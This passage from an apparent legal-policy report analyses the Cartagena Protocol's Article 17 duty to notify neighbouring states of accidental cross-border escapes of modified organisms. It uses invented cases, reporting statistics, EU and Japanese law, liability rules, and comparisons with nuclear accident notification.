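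Article 17 also does not mention what a government ought to have known. IUCN thinks knowledge can be inferred from the facts, and expects disputes about it. If river wardens had been sending the ministry reports of strange fish for weeks, a court could conclude that the ministry knew, even if the minister denied it. The International Court of Justice reasoned this way in the 1949 Corfu Channel case, when it found that Albania must have known about mines in waters it watched closely.

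The case is different if the country has no river wardens and the ministry really does not know. The guide interprets "knows" in light of the duty to prevent accidental crossings, which it says requires governments to monitor work with modified organisms. It also raises, but does not settle, the question of whether a developing country should have to meet the same standard as one with advanced biotechnology.

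The most defensible position is probably that a government still has a duty to notify if it ignores evidence it already has, but that failing to monitor is a separate breach. The affected state could complain under Article 16 that its neighbour did too little to prevent the escape. It would find it harder to argue that the neighbour failed to pass on something it did not know.

A company's knowledge does not automatically count as the state's. Article 17 refers only to the knowledge of the Party. Under the general law of state responsibility, a private firm's conduct is attributed to the state only if the firm exercises public authority or acts under the state's direction or control, and there seems to be little reason to attribute its knowledge more broadly. A company that hides an escape can therefore prevent the duty from arising. A government laboratory may be different, because its staff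 are state officials.

One option put to the negotiators in Koester's note would have solved this by requiring governments to ensure that users of modified organisms reported accidents to the authorities immediately. Article 17 as adopted contains no such requirement.

### "Appropriate measures to notify"

The Party must take "appropriate measures to notify", which is softer than the plain duty to notify immediately in the 1998 option. The wording suggests that a government has done its part if it sends its warning to the right office, even if nobody there opens the message.

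The phrase may also impose a duty of due diligence. IUCN reads it as requiring each Party to have the laws and administrative arrangements it needs to issue a warning. A country whose laws let companies keep escapes secret would struggle to meet that standard, so this reading partly replaces the lost rule on company reports.

Parties must prepare in advance, because Article 2 requires each of them to take the legal and administrative measures necessary to carry out the Protocol. This applies even though Article 17 asks for measures only once a Party "knows" of an occurrence, when it is too late to pass a law. The word "appropriate" in Article 17(1) softens the duty to take measures, but it does not excuse a late warning. The last sentence of Article 17(1) requires notification "as soon as" the Party knows, without that qualifier.

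### Escapes that involve a non-Party

For the purposes of Article 17, Article 3(k) counts movement "between Parties and non-Parties" as transboundary. The word "between" covers both directions, but only Parties have a duty to warn. If modified fish escape in a non-Party and swim into a Party, the crossing is a transboundary movement. However, it does not fit the 2016 definition of an unintentional transboundary movement, which requires the release to have happened in the Party whose border the organism crosses.

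The fish might then swim on into a third country. The Party in the middle probably would not have to warn that country, because the release took place upstream, outside the middle Party's jurisdiction. Treating the fish's arrival in its territory as a new release would stretch the meaning of "release".

Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile and Russia are not Parties to the Protocol, but they belong to its parent Convention. Article 14 of the Convention requires them to notify other states of "imminent or grave danger" to those states' biodiversity, subject to the qualifications already mentioned. IUCN regards this as a higher threshold than the Protocol's "significant adverse effects". The United States is not a Party to either treaty, so it has only whatever duty customary law imposes.

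### Three invented cases

Suppose each of these accidents happens in a Party, close to its border.

- **Fish farm:** A flood washes fertile modified trout into a river that leads to the next country, where a rare native trout could breed with them and decline. The farm rings the ministry that morning.
- **Lorry:** A lorry overturns and spills modified maize. Birds could carry kernels over the border, but maize rarely survives without farmers and has no wild relatives in the area. The police tell the ministry.
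- **Beetles:** Modified beetles that attack native trees escape from a private laboratory. The company conceals it, and the ministry has no other sign of the escape.

| Condition | Fish farm | Lorry | Beetles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence under the Party's jurisdiction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crossing happens or may happen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Significant harm likely | Yes | **No** | Yes |
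| Party knows | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Must the Party notify? | Yes, at once | No | Not until the ministry finds out |

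## What the notifying state must do

Only one government in those invented cases, the one with the flooded fish farm, has to send a warning immediately. It should already be able to look up whom to contact in the Biosafety Clearing-House, where each neighbour that is a Party must have a contact point.

A government that fails to name a contact point mostly harms itself, because it may miss a warning. In 2012, nine years after the Protocol took effect, the Parties were still urging governments that had not registered one to do so. Their decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Unintentional transboundary movements of living modified organisms (Article 17)*, also urged them to set up a mechanism for emergency measures. Article 17 does not require contact points to be staffed at night, which may matter a good deal in a flood.

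### How soon is "as soon as"?

The article requires a Party to give notice "as soon as" it knows of the situation and to consult the other states "immediately", but it sets no deadline in hours or days.

Suppose the farm's pond wall broke at two in the morning, 40 kilometres upstream of the border, and the farm rang the ministry at seven. Floodwater moving at one metre per second would reach the border in about 11 hours, so the first modified trout could cross at around one in the afternoon. That would leave the ministry about six hours to warn the neighbouring state. Under a fixed limit of 24 hours, the ministry could comply and still send the warning after the trout had crossed.

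With other organisms, there is far more time to give notice. If a lorry spills modified seed in autumn and the seed cannot sprout before spring, a day's delay does very little harm. An open standard suits both cases, but it makes a breach hard to prove. A ministry that spends three days checking the farm's figures can maintain that it gave notice as soon as it was sure, and the neighbour cannot point to a missed deadline.

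Still, Article 17's list of what a notice should contain counts against those three days. It refers to "estimated" quantities, an "estimated" date and "available" information, so the drafters seem to have expected governments to send notice before they had complete information. The article does not mention follow-up notices, but the duty to consult would presumably cover anything the ministry learns later.

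### Who receives the notice

The ministry must notify every state that the escape affects or could affect. For the trout, that means the country across the border and probably the next one downstream, even if the fish would take weeks to get there.

The notice must also go to the Biosafety Clearing-House. The CBD Secretariat's published text joins the recipients with "and", so posting the notice on the Clearing-House does not replace warning neighbouring states directly. A direct warning also makes practical sense, since an official downstream is unlikely to be watching the website when the notice appears.

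The ministry must also notify relevant international organisations "where appropriate". The article does not name any, but obvious choices would be the joint commission for the river, if the two countries have one, and the World Health Organization, if the organism might make people ill.

### A notice for the escaped trout

Article 17(3) lists five items for the notice. The ministry's first message might read like this:

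| What the article lists | Draft notice |
|---|---|
| (a) Estimated quantities, and the organism's characteristics or traits | Up to 4,200 trout, averaging 300 grams. The farm counted 12,000 last week and 7,800 this morning. The fish carry an added growth-hormone gene and reach market size in about half the usual time. They are fertile. |
| (b) Circumstances and estimated date of the release, and the organism's use in the state of origin | Floodwater broke a pond wall at about 02:00 on 9 September, 40 km above the border. The ministry has approved these trout for farming as food, in enclosed ponds only. |
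| (c) Possible harm to biodiversity, risks to health, and ways to manage the risk | The trout can breed with the rare native trout, which spawn from November, and their offspring may displace it. The ministry knows of no risk to people who eat them. Options: close the fish ladders into the spawning streams until the native trout need them in October; net the slower pools once the flood drops; stun fish with an electric current, remove the modified ones and return the rest; ask anglers to keep and report any they catch. |
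| (d) Any other relevant information | The farm clips one small fin, just in front of the tail, from every fish, so crews can recognise them by sight. Offspring will not have this mark. The farm's genetic test can identify them, and the ministry will send the method today. Nobody knows how many fish survived the flood. |
| (e) A contact for further information | The duty officer at the fisheries department, with a number that somebody answers day and night. |

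The article provides only that a notice "should" include these items, so leaving one out is not clearly a breach.

The clipped fin may be the most useful fact in the notice, yet it appears under "other relevant information" because the list has no item for how to detect the organism. Without a visible mark or a test, crews downstream could not tell these trout from ordinary ones that had escaped from another farm. The 2012 decision partly makes up for the omission by encouraging Parties, when they choose a response, to draw on the Protocol's risk assessment guidance and its earlier decisions about detecting modified organisms.

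A ministry may find item (c) uncomfortable to write, because it must describe the damage that a fish it approved might cause, in a document that anyone can read in the registry. It may be tempted to send a vague notice, which would be hard to challenge because the article covers only "available" information on harm and does not require the ministry to commission any research.

### What consultation gives the neighbour

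Article 17(4) requires the state of origin to consult the other states "to enable them to determine appropriate responses and initiate necessary action". A state that read out its notice but refused to take questions would hardly serve that purpose.

In the trout case, each side has facts that the other needs. The upstream ministry knows how big the fish are and whether a second pond is about to give way. The downstream biologists know where the native trout spawn and which fish ladders they could close. Six hours is probably too little time to stop the first fish, because nets tear in a flood, but it may be enough to shut the ladders before the fish reach them. The two governments then have about two months to catch as many fish as they can before spawning begins.

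If the governments disagree, the neighbour's position is weak. Article 17 gives it no power to stop the farm from putting the same trout back into a repaired pond, and no right to inspect the farm or send its own people to count the remaining fish. The article sets no deadline for the talks to begin, end or produce a plan. It also does not require the state of origin to pay for boats, nets or the neighbour's cancelled fishing season.

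These gaps matter less on the first day than later. In the first few hours, a downstream government mostly needs information, which it is entitled to. By the following spring, it may have spent a lot of money dealing with fish that came from another state.

### Who takes emergency measures, and where

The consultation is meant to help the affected states act, so the emergency measures in Article 17(4) are mainly for those states to take, on their own territory. A government still needs its neighbour's consent to send crews over the border, and Article 17 does not change that requirement.

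Article 16, on preventing accidental crossings, requires the state of origin to contain the organism on its side. Mending the pond wall and netting the river above the border would both fall under this duty. The notification article does not expressly require containment.

The Protocol lists no emergency measures, and the sensible ones depend heavily on the organism.

Crews usually have time to pull up, mow or spray modified plants before they flower. They can also clean machinery that might carry seed to other fields and check the site again in later seasons. These checks matter for a crop such as oilseed rape, whose seeds can lie dormant in the soil for years. If pollen has already reached a wild relative, the authorities also have to look for hybrids, which is far more work.

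Escaped fish are harder to remove because nobody can see most of them. Nets, barriers and electric fishing catch some. In a closed pond or small lake, authorities sometimes use rotenone, a poison that kills nearly every fish in the water, but it would be a poor choice for a river with a rare native trout.

When the organism is an insect, the government first has to find out how far it has spread, often with traps baited with a scent that attracts it. The government can then spray the affected area and stop people moving plants or timber that might carry eggs. For some species it can also release large numbers of sterile males, so that many wild females mate without producing young. These measures work badly if only one side of the border takes them, and they may not work at all against a gene drive.

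### How the duty reaches companies

Everything so far depends on the farm's call at seven that morning, which only domestic law can require.

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1946/2003* (2003) shows how a legislature can tighten the duty on governments and still leave companies out of it. Article 14 of the regulation uses nearly the same trigger as the Protocol, including the likelihood of significant harm. It then departs from the treaty in several ways:

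- The member state must also inform the public, the European Commission and all the other member states, whether or not the organism could reach them.
- It must inform other governments "without delay". The treaty's softer phrase about taking "appropriate measures" survives only for informing the public.
- The notice "shall" contain the five items, which an annex copies almost word for word, where the treaty has "should".

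The regulation's preamble adds that governments should take the precautionary principle into account when applying the regulation. Within the EU, this strengthens the case for sending a warning when nobody has tested how harmful an organism is.

Article 14 does not mention the company that lost the organism. The duties that the regulation imposes on exporters concern planned shipments. The regulation also requires member states to penalise infringements, but a company can hardly infringe Article 14, which does not bind it.

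The regulation is also unclear about confidentiality. It forbids governments to pass on confidential information, but lists facts that nobody may keep secret, such as the general description of an organism and any plans for emergency response. That list covers documents about exports, not Article 14 warnings. If the fish farm claimed that its inserted gene was a trade secret, the regulation does not make clear whether the ministry could describe the gene to the country downstream.

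Other EU laws do apply to companies. Under the 2001 directive on deliberate releases, whoever runs an approved field trial must immediately tell the authorities about any unintended change that could affect the risks. A separate directive requires laboratories to report accidents immediately, but it covers only micro-organisms. A laboratory that lost modified fish from a tank would therefore have to check its national law for any duty to report the loss.

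The United Kingdom kept the EU regulation, including the gap, when it left the Union. On the government's legislation website, Article 14 of *Regulation (EC) No 1946/2003* (2003) is still addressed to "Member States", under a note that some changes are outstanding.

Japan's 2003 statute on modified organisms, often called the Cartagena Act, is more direct and places the duty on the people who use the organisms. If an accident at a contained facility breaches containment, the user must immediately take emergency measures and promptly notify the responsible minister. This is the better model for making Article 17 work. A company can still keep quiet, but doing so is illegal.

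### The Supplementary Protocol on damage

The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol covers repairing the damage and paying for it, which Article 17 leaves out. It mostly uses what its negotiators called an administrative approach, in which a public authority orders the company to act without anyone having to win a lawsuit first.

That approach was a compromise. *Nagoya-KL Supplementary Protocol* (Nijar and Gan, 2012) reports that governments missed their 2008 deadline for agreeing on liability rules and settled on the outline of a binding treaty based on administrative orders, with one provision on civil liability and some non-binding guidelines. Gurdial Singh Nijar negotiated for Malaysia throughout, so this is an insider's account. It describes a last round of talks in Nagoya in October 2010 that nearly collapsed several times. The remaining disputes were about products made from modified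 organisms and whether companies should have to hold insurance or some other financial security.

The duties fall on the "operator", which the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Nagoya – Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol* (2011) defines as anyone in direct or indirect control of the organism. Domestic law determines whether that includes the permit holder, the developer, the carrier or others. For the trout, it would surely include the farm, and perhaps the company that created the fish.

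Once damage has occurred, Article 5 works as follows:

1. The operator must immediately inform the authority, evaluate the damage and take reasonable measures in response. These can mean containing the organism or restoring what it harmed.
2. The authority identifies the operator that caused the damage, makes its own evaluation and decides which measures the operator must take.
3. If the operator does nothing, the authority may do the work itself. It has a right to recover the cost.
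4. The authority should give reasons for its orders, and the operator must have a way to challenge them under domestic law.

Domestic law must also require the operator to take preventive measures before any damage occurs if the available information shows a "sufficient likelihood" of damage without a timely response. The farm, for example, could not wait to see whether the trout bred before acting.

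However, the duty to inform the authority applies "in the event of damage", while the provision on likely damage mentions only response measures. Read literally, the Supplementary Protocol requires the farm to try to recapture its fish in September but not to tell the ministry about them until the native trout have been harmed. A country can easily go further in its own law, as Japan has, but the protocol itself does not require the early company report on which notification under Article 17 depends.

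It expressly covers damage from unintentional movements under Article 17, as well as from illegal ones. This gives the downstream country's own authority a right to charge the operator for the clean-up, which it would otherwise lack. Collecting the money could be difficult, because the farm is in another country and the treaty has no procedure for enforcing one state's orders in another. A government may also exempt operators in cases of "act of God or force majeure", and the farm would certainly argue that an exceptional flood was one.

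The state of origin still does not have to pay merely because the fish came from its territory. But the Supplementary Protocol does not change the general law of state responsibility, so the neighbour could bring a claim against the state of origin for breaching a duty of its own, for instance by waiting a week to pass on the farm's report.

The Supplementary Protocol also lists factors for judging whether harm is "significant", a word that Article 17 uses without defining. They include whether natural recovery will undo the change within a reasonable time, how extensive the change is, whether the ecosystem can still provide goods and services, and how much people's health suffers. These factors do not bind anyone applying Article 17, because the Supplementary Protocol does not amend the Cartagena Protocol. A ministry could still find them useful when judging whether harm from an escaped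 fish would be significant.

### Membership and use

The Supplementary Protocol took effect on 5 March 2018. The Biosafety Clearing-House lists 55 Parties, including the European Union, India, Japan, Mexico and Nigeria. The newest is Malta, which ratified in June 2025. Brazil signed in 2012 but has not ratified, and China and South Africa have neither signed nor ratified.

A Party's implementing law must also apply to damage from organisms that arrive from non-Parties. If modified fish swam from the United States into Mexico and did damage there, Mexican law would have to cover the damage, although that might not make it easier for a Mexican authority to collect from an American company.

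There seems to be no public record of any authority ordering an operator to act under the treaty. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Nagoya-Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol on Liability and Redress* (2024), a decision from the Cali meeting, mentions no such case. It regrets that few have ratified the treaty, reminds Parties to name the authorities that would give the orders, and notes that only a few Parties have reported on financial security.

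This may be partly because the treaty is young and limited in scope. It covers only movements that began after it took effect for the country the organism entered, and only damage that is significant and observable. In 2022 the Parties decided to review its effectiveness for the first time alongside the fifth review of the Cartagena Protocol, and in Cali they invited governments to supply material for that review in their next national reports.

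## How often states have notified

Governments have hardly ever used Article 17. Most of the evidence comes from the national reports that Parties file every few years, in which they state whether they have heard of any accidental crossings and, if so, whom they told. The Convention on Biological Diversity counted the answers in the second round of reports, and its *Analysis of Information Contained in the Third National Reports* (2016) did the same for the third.

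| | Second reports (to end of 2011) | Third reports (to August 2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Parties that reported | 143 of 161 | 124 of 170 |
| Had never heard of a possible accidental crossing | 133 | 119 |
| Had heard of at least one | 9 | 5 |
| Answered the follow-up questions | 8 | 5 |
| Notified every time | 2 | 1 |
| Notified some of the time | 0 | 1 |
| Did not notify | 6 | 3 |

The six governments in the second round that never notified anyone did not necessarily break the treaty. The question covered movements "to or from" a Party's territory. A government that found foreign maize in its fields had nobody to warn unless the maize might spread further.

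The third round also suggests that some warnings never reached the public registry. Three governments said they had not notified everyone the question listed, which included the affected states and the Biosafety Clearing-House. But three of the four that answered the next question said they had told the affected state but not the Clearing-House. These were probably much the same governments. If so, four of the five had warned a neighbour at least once. Only one Party claimed to have notified everyone every time, including the Clearing-House, but it apparently had not, because the CBD looked for its records and found none.

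Later reporting rounds provide less information. By January 2020, 99 of 171 Parties had filed complete fourth reports. The CBD's *Analysis of Information for the Assessment and Review* (2020) uses these reports to count laboratories, contact points and emergency plans, but does not give the number of crossings or warnings.

In the fifth round, 135 Parties had reported by June 2026, according to the CBD's *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (2026). The committee noted that "in numerous instances" governments had described illegal or unintentional crossings in these reports without sharing the information through the Clearing-House. It did not separate illegal crossings from unintentional ones, so the number of accidents is unclear, but "numerous" suggests more than the handful reported in earlier rounds.

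The current review of the Protocol may not show how often states have notified. The indicators in the CBD's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* don't include the number of accidental crossings or notifications. They do include the percentage of Parties with measures to prevent and address such crossings, but a country can count toward that percentage with a law it has never used.

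### How far to trust the answers

Parties assess themselves in these reports, and some overstate what they have done. In the second round, 93 Parties said they had given the Clearing-House details of their Article 17 contact point. According to the CBD, the Clearing-House had details for only 71 Parties at about that time, so at least 22 governments were probably mistaken. In the third round, 24 Parties said they had used the Clearing-House to share decisions on importing modified crops for food, feed or processing, but the CBD found such records from only 18.

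Some answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. In the second round, 23 Parties said they had taken emergency measures after hearing of a release that might cross a border, but only nine said they had heard of one. The question about hearing of releases covered only the reporting period, which may explain part of the gap. Officials may also have interpreted the questions differently. Both counts predate the 2016 definitions, so a ministry that treated stray seed in a cargo as an illegal import could truthfully answer "never".

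Trends are even less reliable than single figures. In both the second and third rounds, 80 Parties said they had a mechanism for emergency measures, so the share rose from 56 to 65 per cent only because fewer Parties reported. In the third round, half the Parties said they could take appropriate measures after an accidental release, and in the fourth, 70 per cent said something similar. But the fourth-round figure covers only Parties with earlier answers to compare, and among those the share had risen by four percentage points.

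### The incidents governments described

Four Parties described releases on their own territory in their second reports. Mexico, the Netherlands and Sweden (where the accidental release involved a potato) saw no need for a wider warning. Zambia told the exporter but did not notify any other state, any international organisation or the Clearing-House. The Convention on Biological Diversity does not explain why.

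The harm threshold seems to have mattered less in these cases than one might expect. Sweden said it saw no environmental risk, but all three governments that gave reasons relied on the view that the organism would not cross a border, or in Sweden's case would not leave the EU. They therefore did not need to consider what the organism might do in a neighbouring state.

Four other governments, those of Angola, the Czech Republic, France and Honduras, reported that modified organisms had come in unintentionally with imported food or seed. Ghana said it was aware of potential transfers into its territory, and Venezuela suspected some but had not verified them. The summary mentions no warning from a state of origin in any of these six cases. Some of the shipments may have come from countries outside the Protocol, and the exporting governments may have known no more than the importing ones.

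Two well-known cases since then did not depend on governments filling in a form.

In 2015 Teemu Teeri, a Finnish plant biologist, noticed bright orange petunias in planters outside Helsinki's railway station. Petunias do not normally make orange pigment, but German researchers had engineered some to do so in the 1980s by inserting a maize gene. Tests showed that the Helsinki plants carried the gene too. In April 2017 Finland's food safety authority told sellers to withdraw several varieties, and authorities elsewhere in Europe and in the United States soon found more. One variety had won an American gardening award for 2014.

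Breeders and garden centres had been sending these plants across borders for years, apparently without knowing they were modified. The authorities saw no danger to people or the environment, so Article 17's harm condition was not met. Even if it had been, nobody could have sent a warning earlier, because nobody knew about the modification. A country that had received the plants raised the alarm.

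The other case began in 2017, when a few wheat plants survived weedkiller on an access road in the south of Alberta, a Canadian province that borders the United States. Tests showed that they carried a modification that no country had approved for commercial wheat. Canada was not a Party, so it had no duty to notify anyone under Article 17. Its food inspection agency still told the public and Canada's trading partners in June 2018, and said it had no evidence that the wheat had spread beyond the site. Japan and South Korea suspended purchases of Canadian wheat despite this, but resumed them within weeks.

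### Few crossings, or few that anyone notices?

A high threshold for harm cannot easily explain why 133 Parties, and later 119, had never heard of an accidental crossing, because the question did not mention harm. A government that knew of harmless pollen drifting over its border should have answered yes. Either crossings are rare or governments mostly do not find out about them.

The best evidence that accidental crossings are rare comes from the countries most likely to notice them. In the third round of reporting, all 18 reporting Parties from the Western European and Others Group said they could detect and monitor potentially harmful modified organisms. Only five Parties worldwide had heard of a crossing, and at least two of those appear to have been African, which would mean that at least 15 of the 18 had heard of none.

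There has also been little sign that neighbouring states have felt wronged. A Party can complain to the Compliance Committee about another Party, but the CBD reported that the committee had received no admissible complaints by 2020. This is weaker evidence, since governments rarely bring formal complaints against each other under environmental treaties, and a country cannot complain about an organism it has not found.

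The countries best at detecting escaped modified organisms are often not the ones with the most to detect. Western European farmers grow few modified crops, so the region is a poor place to test how often modified organisms escape. Among the Parties, Brazil, India and Paraguay grow far more.

The second reports suggest that states report more accidental crossings when they look for them. Five of the eight governments that answered the follow-up questions belonged to the Western European and Others Group, which has about an eighth of the Protocol's Parties. These countries grow few modified crops, so they are unlikely to have had most of the world's accidental crossings. They may import more or fill in forms more carefully, but better detection is the more obvious explanation.

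That ability is unequal across regions. Each column gives the share of responding Parties that answered yes in the round for which the figure is available.

| Region | Contact point registered (second) | Can detect harmful organisms (third) | Has emergency mechanism (third) | Has reliable laboratory access (fourth) | Can respond to an accidental crossing (fourth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 59% | 62% | 62% | 79% | 53% |
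| Asia and the Pacific | 54% | 71% | 54% | 89% | 67% |
| Central and Eastern Europe | 63% | 88% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 71% | 68% | 27% | 69% | 38% |
| Western Europe and others | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Small island states were worse off than any region. In the third round, 27 per cent said they could detect potentially harmful modified organisms, and none said it could monitor them. The CBD records one government in Asia and the Pacific that had "no mechanisms and no local capacity" for Article 17, and three that described their borders as "porous".

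States that have a plan may also be unable to carry it out. In Africa, 62 per cent of Parties in the third round had an emergency mechanism, but only 31 per cent said they could take appropriate measures after an accidental release. In the fourth round, 20 per cent of African Parties thought they had enough biosafety staff, compared with 87 per cent in the Western European and Others Group.

The clearest improvement has been in the number of Parties with contact points. The share with one listed in the Clearing-House rose from 44 per cent at the time of the second reports to 78 per cent in January 2020. In June 2026 the CBD named 25 Parties that still had none, including Tanzania, Romania and Brazil, one of the world's largest growers of modified crops. None of the 25 was in the Western European and Others Group. Brazil could send a warning without a contact point, however, so the missing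 contact points explain little of why states have sent so few notifications.

### A laboratory finds what it looks for

Before their 2018 meeting, the Parties were asked what their laboratories could do, and 32 replied, according to the CBD's *Unintentional Transboundary Movements and Emergency Measures (Article 17)* (2018). Of these, 28 had at least one laboratory able to detect and identify modified organisms. Some had the latest equipment and certified methods, while others relied on simple strip tests or could do only limited DNA analysis.

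A strip test works like a home pregnancy test. An inspector crushes a leaf or seed in liquid and dips in a strip, and a line appears if a particular protein is present. The test is cheap and quick, but it misses any organism whose inserted gene does not make that protein.

The usual DNA test, the polymerase chain reaction, is more sensitive:

1. The laboratory extracts DNA from the sample.
2. It adds short pieces of DNA, called primers, that match the two ends of the stretch it wants to find.
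3. Repeated heating and cooling copies that stretch, roughly doubling the amount each time.
4. If the stretch was there to begin with, there is soon enough of it to measure. If it was not, the primers have nothing to copy.

To test for a modification, a laboratory must already know at least part of the inserted sequence. Many modified crops share a few stretches of DNA, and a test for those can show that a plant is modified but not which modified crop it is. An organism with none of these stretches can be mistaken for an unmodified one.

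To confirm a result, the laboratory also needs reference material, a sample known to contain the organism. If the test doesn't detect the organism in the reference material, the test has failed, and a negative result from the field is weak evidence that the organism is absent. For an organism still in trials, the developer may be the only one with the sequence and the reference material.

The Parties adopted decision CP-9/11 in Egypt in 2018. According to the CBD's *What has been done on Unintentional Transboundary Movements and Emergency Measures*, it encourages them to require "the responsible operator" of a modified organism to provide information on reference materials or access to them. An earlier draft said "exporters" instead. The change is useful for Article 17 because an escaped organism has no exporter, though it may have an operator.

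However, the decision is only an encouragement, and it applies once somebody has thought to test. Collecting samples takes people, and in the fourth round 41 per cent of Parties had trained no customs officers to detect modified organisms. The CBD's *Assessment and Review of the Effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* (2020) reports that some Parties worried that they could not detect such organisms and so could not tell when one crossed a border.

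### The cost of going public

Even a government that detects a crossing may leave it off the registry, since crossings below the harm threshold require no notice. It may also fear losing trade. Canada disclosed a find of modified wheat in Alberta that it considered harmless, and briefly lost two important customers. Other governments might conclude that they should announce only what they must.

No government is likely to give this as its reason in a national report. There is some indirect evidence, though, in what Parties choose to post. For several kinds of information, the fourth reports asked whether the government had any and, if so, whether it had sent it to the Clearing-House. The CBD gives these results:

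| Information | Share of Parties with the information that had posted it |
|---|---|
| Decisions on domestic use of modified crops for food, feed or processing | 83% |
| Decisions on importing such crops | 82% |
| Decisions on importing organisms for release | 73% |
| Summaries of risk assessments | 69% |
| Agreements with other countries | 54% |
| Cases of illegal crossings | 33% |

Governments were much more willing to post their decisions on the registry than to post illegal crossings. The share for illegal crossings had also fallen by 17 percentage points since the baseline, while the other shares had risen. This is what one would expect if governments kept incidents off the registry out of embarrassment or fear for their exports.

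Only 15 Parties had information on illegal crossings; five posted it and ten did not. Some of those ten may still have been investigating. Officials who post import decisions every month know the procedure, but an official who handles one illegal shipment in a career may not know that the registry has a form for it. The figures also concern illegal crossings, which carry more blame than accidental ones.

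Fear of publicity is also consistent with the third-round answers. Three governments told the affected state but not the Clearing-House. They may have wanted to warn a neighbour without alarming their customers, or they may have thought a phone call was enough.

The evidence suggests that warnings have been rare because few crossings were both noticed and serious enough for the government concerned to think that Article 17 applied. The biggest doubt is about how many crossings were detected, particularly outside Europe. The article's high threshold helps to explain why governments that did find something often did nothing further. The trade motive is plausible, but most of the evidence for it concerns the registry, and governments may have warned each other privately.

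The reports cannot show how many harmful crossings went unnoticed. They also cannot show whether a ministry judged harm unlikely honestly or to protect its exports, since in either case it would report that no notice was due. The Parties would learn more from regular testing of fields and rivers on both sides of a few borders, done by scientists independent of the state of origin, than from another round of questionnaires.

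## Emergency notification for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks

Under Article 17, the government responsible for sending a warning also decides whether one is required. The treaty systems for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks face the same difficulty, because the state that first learns of the danger often has good reasons to keep quiet. The nuclear treaty requires a warning on weaker evidence of harm than Article 17 does. The health rules add a 24-hour deadline and let an international organisation follow up outbreaks that governments have not reported.

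### The nuclear convention

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn other countries. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and staff at first suspected a leak at their own plant. Sweden demanded an explanation, and that evening, nearly three days after the explosion, Soviet media carried a brief statement that there had been an accident. Foreign experts did not get a full account until late August.

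No treaty had required the Soviet Union to warn Sweden about the Chernobyl explosion. Governments closed that gap unusually quickly, adopting the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion. It took effect a month later. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civil nuclear energy, made this speed possible. Its members included both Cold War blocs, it employed nuclear engineers as well as treaty lawyers, and it had published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents in 1985. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, including the World Health Organization (WHO).

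The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (full text from the Centre for International Law) requires a state to notify others of an accident if two conditions are met. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape, and it must have crossed or be able to cross a border in a release that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

This threshold is lower than Article 17's because harm abroad only has to be possible and the duty can arise before anything has escaped. If a reactor near a border loses its cooling and the operators expect a leak, the government must warn its neighbours at once. Under Article 17, a government watching floodwater rise around a tank of modified fish may wait until the fish are out. But the nuclear convention does not define "radiological safety significance", so the state where the accident happened still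 judges how much radiation is enough to matter to its neighbours.

The government sends its information in stages. It must "forthwith" give the IAEA and the states at risk the nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location of the accident. It must then promptly supply whatever it knows about the following, with updates at suitable intervals:

- the facility, the cause and how the accident may develop
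- what has escaped, how much of it and at what effective height
- current and forecast weather and water conditions
- the results of radiation monitoring
- the protective measures it has taken or plans to take
- how it expects the release to behave over time

The release height is included because winds vary with altitude, so a plume that rises a kilometre may come down in a different country from one that stays near the ground. A neighbouring state can use these figures to work out where and when the fallout will land. Nothing on Article 17's list for modified organisms is as practical.

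The IAEA passes the first notice on to the convention's parties, its own members and any other state at risk. It also keeps a list of national contact points, which must be available at all times. However, the convention gives the IAEA no power to investigate an accident or to demand an answer from a government that stays silent. The closest provision lets a country that has no nuclear activities of its own, but borders a nuclear state outside the convention, ask the IAEA to study whether it could have its own radiation monitoring system. The IAEA must carry out the study if asked.

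The convention covers only some military accidents. It applies to "any nuclear reactor wherever located", including reactors on warships, and to fuel plants, waste stores, transport and radioisotopes, but its list omits nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, states "may" report other accidents. The five recognised nuclear powers have declared that they would report accidents involving nuclear weapons, but other governments have no way to enforce those declarations.

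On the same day, governments adopted a companion treaty on assistance after nuclear accidents. A state that needs help can ask any other party, or the IAEA, for experts and equipment, whether or not the accident happened on its own territory. Each party it asks must promptly decide whether it can help, but may refuse or ask for reimbursement. Brazil sought help in 1987, after scavengers in the city of Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source and four people died. A government that admits to an accident may therefore receive help as well as blame.

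### Nuclear releases since Chernobyl

Japan was in contact with the IAEA within hours of the earthquake and tsunami that crippled the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011. That was a great improvement on 1986, but the accident was on live television, so no government could have hidden it. A better test of the duty to notify came on 4 April, when the plant's operator began discharging about 11,500 tonnes of weakly contaminated water into the Pacific. South Korea complained that it had received no warning. Japanese ministers maintained that the water would do no significant harm abroad, the kind of judgement the convention leaves to the state of origin.

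Nobody sent a warning when ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal found in spent nuclear fuel, spread across Europe in the autumn of 2017. Monitoring stations detected it from the end of September. The IAEA asked its members for information, but no government reported an accident. French scientists calculated in November that the cloud had probably come from between the Volga and the Urals. Later that month, about eight weeks after the release, Russia's weather service confirmed very high readings near the Mayak fuel reprocessing plant in the southern Urals. Mayak denied being the source, and Russia has never reported an accident there.

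Russia may not have broken the convention even if the ruthenium came from Mayak. The amounts that reached other countries were harmless, so the release may never have been of "radiological safety significance" to them. But its neighbours could not know that in advance, and had to work out themselves what was in the air.

They could do so only because radiation is easy to detect with the right instruments. A government can still withhold its own readings. An explosion at a Russian naval test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five people on 8 August 2019 and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. Two days later, two Russian stations in the international network that monitors nuclear tests stopped sending data. Russia responded that sending the data was voluntary.

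### The 24-hour clock for disease

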